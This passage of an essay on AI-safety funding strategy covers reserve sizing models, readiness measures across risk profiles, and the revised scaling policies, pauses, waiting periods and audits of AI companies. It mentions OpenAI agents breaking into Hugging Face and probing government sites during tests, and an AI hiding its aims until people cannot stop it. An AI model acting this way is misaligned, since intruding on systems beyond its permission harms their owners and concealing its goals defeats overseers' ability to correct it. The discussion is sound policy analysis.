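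Funders may also be unable to buy access to the best models. Cotra expects these models to be on sale at the start of crunch time, because several companies are closely matched and need the revenue, but she is unsure how long that would last. A funder with its own chips would still need a company's permission to run the latest model on them. Restrictions like OpenAI's on GPT-6 Astra could stop a funder from buying exactly the skill it needs for defence.

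Grant approval also takes time. When Cotra described Coefficient Giving's process, a junior employee had to convince a manager, who had to convince someone more senior, sometimes through four layers. Nobody would let a junior employee commit a billion dollars this way, and senior staff might hesitate for months for fear of wasting it on a false alarm. Coefficient Giving has since simplified its process, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It recently approved $10 million 12 days after the first conversation, though that is a hundredth of the sum Cotra had in mind.

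A funder that had automated its own work would find the decision easier, because its staff would have seen firsthand what AI could do. Cotra worries more about AI being excellent at mathematics and technical safety research but still bad at choosing grants. The funder would then need to spend far more money, far faster, with about the same number of staff.

### A two-period example

A small model, much simpler than Cook and Corlouer's, shows how these obstacles affect the best size for a reserve. A funder has 100 units of money and spends x now and saves y for crunch time, so x + y = 100. It wants to maximise

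a√x + s·b√(g·y).

The square roots represent diminishing returns. The factors a and b are how useful money is now and at crunch time, g is how much the reserve grows, and s is the chance that the funder can still use it when the time comes. At the best split, the last unit does as much good in either period, which gives

x/100 = 1/(1 + s²b²g/a²).

In the table, a = 1, b = 2 and g = 1.2, so the same sum achieves twice as much at crunch time and the reserve grows by 20%. The last three columns show how much the funder loses with a particular split compared with the best plan.

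| Chance the reserve is usable (s) | Best share to spend now | Loss from spending 17% now | Loss from spending 45% | Loss from spending 77% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 20% | 5% | 0% |

Even a funder certain of using the reserve should spend something now, because the first units spent do the most good. Halving s, the chance of using the reserve, has the same effect as dividing the reserve's growth by four, and s can fall to 0.5 quite easily. Suppose there is an 80% chance that no disaster ruins the plan first, an 80% chance that the funder recognises crunch time early enough, and an 80% chance that it can then buy good enough AI. If these are independent, s is about 0.51.

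The funder doesn't need to know s precisely, because spending 45% now is at most about 5% worse than the best plan in every row. The larger losses come from choosing an extreme split and being wrong about s.

The model treats the two periods as separate, but money spent now on training or new organisations could make the reserve more useful. Such spending raises b or s as well as producing its own benefit, so the best share to spend now is higher than the table shows.

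### How large a reserve?

William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue for a much larger reserve in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode about research in progress. They say that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow, plausibly 10- to 100-fold, and that markets don't seem to have priced this in. They think donors should spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion, rather than all of it before AGI arrives. MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give only 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029, according to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), which recommends 30–50% instead.

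The reply's main objection is that other donors will get richer too. Many people who plan to give money away hold shares in OpenAI or Anthropic that they can't yet sell. In the reply's example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year supplies half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, everyone else's AI wealth also grows tenfold, and the $10 billion is then about 1% of the trillion dollars given each year. If a donor's impact depends on its share of total funding, waiting removes most of that impact even though the money has grown.

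The two-period model shows how large this disagreement is. Suppose the reserve grows tenfold and s is 0.7. If money is twice as useful at crunch time as now, the donor should spend about 5% now, as in MacAskill's draft. Spending 30–50% now would be best only if money were about half as useful at crunch time as now. So both sides could accept the same forecast of investment returns and still disagree widely about how much to spend now.

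But a donor's future share of funding isn't a perfect measure of usefulness. Ten times as much philanthropic money could do more good if AI labour had become cheap and plentiful, and less if prices had risen with donors' wealth. New donors might also support other causes, so a donor whose priorities few others share has a better reason to save than one who expects many similar donors.

The two sides are closer on what to fund in the meantime. MacAskill accepts that spending now is often best when it lets donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. The reply points out that many ordinary grants do this, because a new organisation needs years to find its role and earn trust. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that groups without a track record may struggle to win over policymakers and laboratories, and that donors who aren't ready before crunch time can't make up for earlier donors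 who held back. It judges giving too early to be much less harmful than giving too late.

Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in a passage quoted in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. He expects later money to achieve little, because people will either have already lost or be winning with plenty of funding. He also objects that investing in AI to pay for safety speeds up the danger. His first argument leaves out a middle case, in which the outcome is still open and safety work needs far more AI labour than companies will provide. Cotra wants funders to prepare for that case.

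Some of the dispute is about values. One participant suggests that MacAskill gives less weight to preventing extinction because he thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are. A donor who shares that view has more reason to save money for shaping what comes after the first dangerous systems than a donor mainly worried about an AI takeover, who would have less use for the money after one.

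### What the other risk profiles change

If people can cause a catastrophe by misusing AI that is well below human level, money spent now protects against that danger and also helps prepare for the later one. In the two-period model, this raises a. Doubling a has the same effect as halving s, so with s = 0.5 it raises the best share to spend now from 45% to 77%. An early catastrophe could also lower s directly, by destroying the fund's investments or forcing the fund to spend them on recovery.

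Slow change also weakens the case for a large reserve. If AI spreads as gradually as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there may be no period when AI labour suddenly becomes much more useful to funders. With b = 1, even a funder certain of being able to use its reserve should spend 45% now. Investments would have longer to grow during a long wait, but the risk that the fund loses its money or drifts from its purpose would also rise.

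If the alignment problem returns with each generation, or rival powers remain after a safe transition, the funder needs to keep some money for a third period. Suppose money is as useful then as at crunch time, has grown by another 20%, and has a 0.4 chance of still being usable. With s = 0.5 for crunch time, the best plan is to spend about 32% now, 38% at crunch time and 30% later. A funder following the two-period plan would spend 55% at crunch time and have nothing left. But if aligned AI removed every later danger, the 30% kept for the third period would be wasted.

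A group that used AI to seize power in a country could confiscate a reserve fund or stop companies from selling to it. Money meant to prevent such a takeover has to be spent while courts, journalists and rival companies can still act on what it pays for.

Under gradual disempowerment, there is no clear signal to release the reserve. Each year may look much like the one before, so the fund's managers could keep waiting indefinitely. Their money may also lose influence as AI-run businesses grow. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* raises a related worry that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment could itself let AI take over.

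A fund with a fixed spending rule doesn't need a signal that crunch time has begun. If each year it earns 5% and then spends a tenth of what it has, it will still hold about 57% of its original value after ten years. But if crunch time began then and nobody noticed, the fund would spend only a tenth of its remaining money in the first 12 months.

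## What should be prepared in advance under each risk profile?

Funders who know how much to spend before crunch time still have to decide what to fund. Nobody knows which risk profile is right, and several may be right at once, so what they fund should be useful even if they guessed the wrong profile.

### Four tests

Four questions help to compare the possible measures:

- How long is the lead time, and is it longer than the warning people are likely to get?
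- Could later AI do the work instead, and still finish before the danger arrives?
- Does the measure work only if people recognise that a particular moment has come?
- How much of its value survives if the assumed risk profile is wrong?

A long lead time matters less if later AI can shorten it, but AI will speed up some kinds of work much more than others. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said she expects AI to be better at tasks where success can be judged quickly. Developers can train a model to write good plans by having people rate them. It is much harder to train one to manage thousands of people and robots for a year while they carry out a plan. An AI might therefore design an excellent mask but be little help in making billions of them.

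Suppose a stockpile of protective equipment takes five years: one for design and planning, and four for building factories, manufacturing and delivery. If AI makes design and planning ten times as fast and the rest 1.25 times as fast, the stockpile still takes 3.3 years. By contrast, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of people searching for new drugs without AI's help. If AI soon transforms drug discovery, their results will matter only until then.

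Some work can't wait because even far more capable AI couldn't do it after the opportunity has passed. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Machine-learning researchers could refuse as a group to work for companies that cross certain lines, but they would lose most of this influence once AI could do their jobs. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who later come to expect a place in such a group will resist limits on it.

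A measure that depends on a trigger can fail even if everything else is ready. People may stay unsure whether crunch time has begun, as Hadshar warned, partly because incentives can distort what they believe. If each advance is modest, they may never agree that anything serious is happening. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest choosing a clear trigger in advance, such as AI automating half the labour of machine-learning researchers. But people would still have to agree whether that means half the hours, half the cost or half the value of the results.

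Choosing between measures depends partly on how each performs under the wrong profile. Suppose a specialised measure does 10 units of good if its profile is right and 1 unit if it is wrong, while a general measure does 5 units either way. The specialised measure does more good on average only if its profile has more than a 44% chance of being right.

### How the measures compare

The ratings in the table are rough judgements, not measurements.

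| Profile | Measure | Lead time | Could later AI do it in time? | Needs a trigger? | Value if the profile is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Protective equipment | Years | Design, yes; manufacture, mostly no | No | High |
| Misuse | Pathogen detection | Years | Analysis, yes; collecting samples, less so | No | High |
| Misuse | Screening of DNA orders | Months for one supplier, years for all | Partly | No | Medium |
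| Misuse | Patching critical software | Months, then continuous | Yes, if organisations install the fixes | No | High |
| Single window | Alignment research usable on early transformative AI | Years | Only after people can trust the AI's work | No | Medium |
| Single window | Emergency plans | Months | Partly | Yes | Medium |
| Single window | Agreed slowdown | Years | Drafting, yes; negotiation, mostly no | Usually | Medium |
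| Gradual disempowerment | Indicators of human influence | Years of data | Analysis, yes; missing records, no | No | Medium |
| Gradual disempowerment | Tax and ownership reform | Years | Drafting, yes; winning votes, no | No | Medium |
| Gradual disempowerment | Human roles kept in law | Years | No | No | Medium |
| Successor alignment | Standards for handing safety work to AI | Months to years | Not safely | At each handover | Medium |
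| Power concentration | Audits for hidden loyalties | Years to develop the methods | Partly, if the auditors can trust their own AI | No | High |
| Power concentration | Shared access to advanced AI | Months to years | No, once one group is far ahead | No | Mixed, since it can increase misuse |
| Power concentration | Expiry dates on emergency powers | Months, before the emergency | No | No | Low, but so is the cost |

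Protective equipment, pathogen detection and patched software are the most useful preparations across the risk profiles. They also protect people from natural epidemics and ordinary criminals, so they would be useful even if AI never became dangerous. They would also make some AI takeovers harder, because a misaligned AI might use the same pathogens or software flaws as a terrorist. Audits of AI models for hidden loyalties are nearly as useful, since a test that can reveal a chief executive's secret instructions may also reveal goals that a model acquired by accident.

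Alignment research has to begin before AI can do most of it, because people must first be able to trust the AI's results. The same problem recurs with each new generation of AI. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report already includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment risk assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but developers have to decide beforehand how much weight to give it and which findings people must check themselves. If they wait until they are in a hurry, they will be tempted to accept whatever lets them continue.

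Indicators of human influence need to be recorded early because future AI systems can't recover a baseline that nobody recorded, such as how much of its work a tax office could do without AI in 2026. Tax and ownership reforms need political support, which will be easier to win while citizens still have bargaining power. Laws that reserve roles for people may protect only the job title, as when a judge signs whatever an AI has drafted. A stronger law would require the court to show regularly that its staff could still do the work themselves.

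Emergency plans depend on a trigger, but Hadshar notes that some of the events they cover may happen outside any crunch time. An agreed slowdown may first require new law. Wiblin suggested to Cotra that AI companies could sign a contract to spend half their computing power on safety, so that none lost its relative position. She thought this would raise serious antitrust problems. If she is right, governments would have to create an exemption first, which could easily take longer than a 12-month window.

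### Frameworks built on thresholds

AI companies already have emergency plans of a kind. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

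A capability threshold suits a danger that appears at an identifiable level of ability. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer should have strong safeguards in place before releasing it, whatever happened with earlier models. A threshold also lets the developer postpone expensive precautions until it needs them.

In practice, it was hard to tell which level a model had reached. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models came close to some thresholds, but that the company could not tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, the tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one.

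Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the company's earlier promise to pause with published safety goals and regular risk reports. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model under this policy if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, argued that if Anthropic stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

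His argument is reasonable for one company, but it fails as a rule for all of them. If two companies had each released a dangerous model, each could use the other's model as a reason to keep going. A pause would then need an agreement or a law.

The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, says that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. An earlier post with the same title reports that many outsiders think the company broke its word, and that some now doubt all such promises from AI companies. Lost trust would be harmful in an emergency, when rivals might have to rely on one another's promises at short notice.

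Thresholds work badly for risks that accumulate slowly, even if a company keeps every promise. Suppose a rule requires action when a single model adds more than one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Ten models that each add an independent 0.8% risk would never trigger it, though together they would create a risk of about 7.7%. Nor would the rule be triggered if human influence were lost because thousands of organisations used models that are each quite safe.

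The new policy does better here. It requires risk reports every three to six months, which Mowshowitz describes as an attempt to show the overall danger, including danger that Anthropic's models add little to because rivals have similar ones. The roadmap sets goals by date rather than by capability. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met one goal in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. The goal was to develop an internal method of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match the combined efforts of its outside testers. But a report on total risk protects people only if somebody acts on it, and the policy no longer specifies when Anthropic must stop.

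### A trigger that depends on a forecast

One of Anthropic's thresholds, that AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, comes close to marking the start of crunch time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article credited jointly to a bot, quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold.

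The two statements are consistent, since one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Acting on a forecast also makes sense if the measurements lag behind events. But it means even the company with the best data had to judge whether the moment had come, and outsiders have much less information.

METR supplied some independent evidence that month. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup. If other causes contributed, AI alone accounted for less than a doubling. METR also concluded that AI could not yet by itself make the most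 important contributions to training a model.

### What pauses achieve

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after incidents. In July, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and in August OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. It paused training again in September, and the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked this second pause to incidents during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

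These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice. But an AI that hides its aims may not cause an incident until people can no longer stop it, and gradual disempowerment may never cause one.

No security incident forced Anthropic's pause later in the year. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks so that it had time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. A six-week pause achieves little unless people already know what to do with the time. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work in recent months, with more than 100 others to follow.

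*Slowing AI* argues that slowing down now mostly doesn't prevent a slowdown later, and may make one easier if it creates suitable rules. The exception is a company's lead, which it can give up only once. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its rivals, a six-week delay would use nearly half of that lead.

Outsiders can't easily check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. The article accepts that some delay happened, because the company also disclosed one in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

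In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks companies need to slow down, but calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. One of his proposals is a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days after any large gain in capability, and to let regulators extend the wait.

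A fixed wait for each generation of AI slows progress most when progress is fastest, and it does so without people having to agree that crunch time has begun. If a generation takes 120 days to develop, a 90-day wait extends that to 210 days, less than double. If AI has cut development to 30 days, the same wait makes each generation take four times as long. Even if development were instant, a company could complete only about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, compared with 26 with a 14-day wait.

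The calculation assumes that research stops during the wait, but it would continue. Researchers could keep using the previous model, or make a series of small improvements that each fell short of a "large" gain. Someone would also have to separate capabilities research from safety research, which Anthropic does itself under the 14-day rule.

### Duties that need no trigger

Ongoing duties work without anyone having to recognise a particular moment. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor who returns every year can notice a slow decline in a company's safeguards that would not be visible from examining any single model.

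Yearly audits are too infrequent for a fast transition. If a 12-month window opened at a random time between audits, it would on average be half over before the next audit began. Amodei therefore also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. His proposed law would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they first use it internally, so outsiders would not have to wait for its release. The authorities could also block the training or use of a model that fell short of safety standards.

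Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that it would constrain a careless company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could satisfy almost any risk-reporting requirement without improving its safety, and that audits do little without consequences. He also thinks current evaluators have less access than promised because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

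Audits of AI companies would also miss most of gradual disempowerment, because it happens in the organisations that use AI. A national statistics office could publish annual indicators of human influence, and auditors of public bodies could check whether staff can still overrule their AI systems.

### Where the measures conflict

Central control of AI makes misuse harder but puts more power in fewer hands, and shared access does the reverse. Some measures avoid this trade-off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. No single government could then control them all, and each government could still restrict the most dangerous AI abilities.

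Where governments do need emergency powers to control AI centrally, an expiry date limits the risk that a small group captures those powers. Suppose the chance of capture is 1% each year. The total risk is about 2% if the powers lapse after two years, but about 26% if they last for 30. However, the expiry date could also end a slowdown in AI development before alignment was solved, so a legislature would need to be able to renew the powers through a process that the people holding them could not control.

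The single-window view and the fear of power concentration also favour different kinds of slowdown. *Slowing AI* considers a temporary ban on training runs above a certain size. This would hold back the leading companies while others caught up, so more companies would have to agree to the next slowdown. Someone who mainly fears a power grab might welcome the smaller lead. A higher price for computing power would instead slow all companies about equally.

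Openness can conflict with slowing down. Anthropic removed much of the detail from METR's published findings. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that details of what had sped up the company's research were commercially sensitive and would also show others how to go faster. He admitted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. One solution is to give the full findings only to a regulator, though the public would then have to trust it.

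Governments face a similar conflict over their own use of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse want civil servants to start training with advanced AI now, so that they can use its advice in a fast-moving crisis. But this would also make agencies more dependent on AI. Regular practice without AI would reduce that dependence, but it would take staff time, and an agency short of money would probably cut this practice first.
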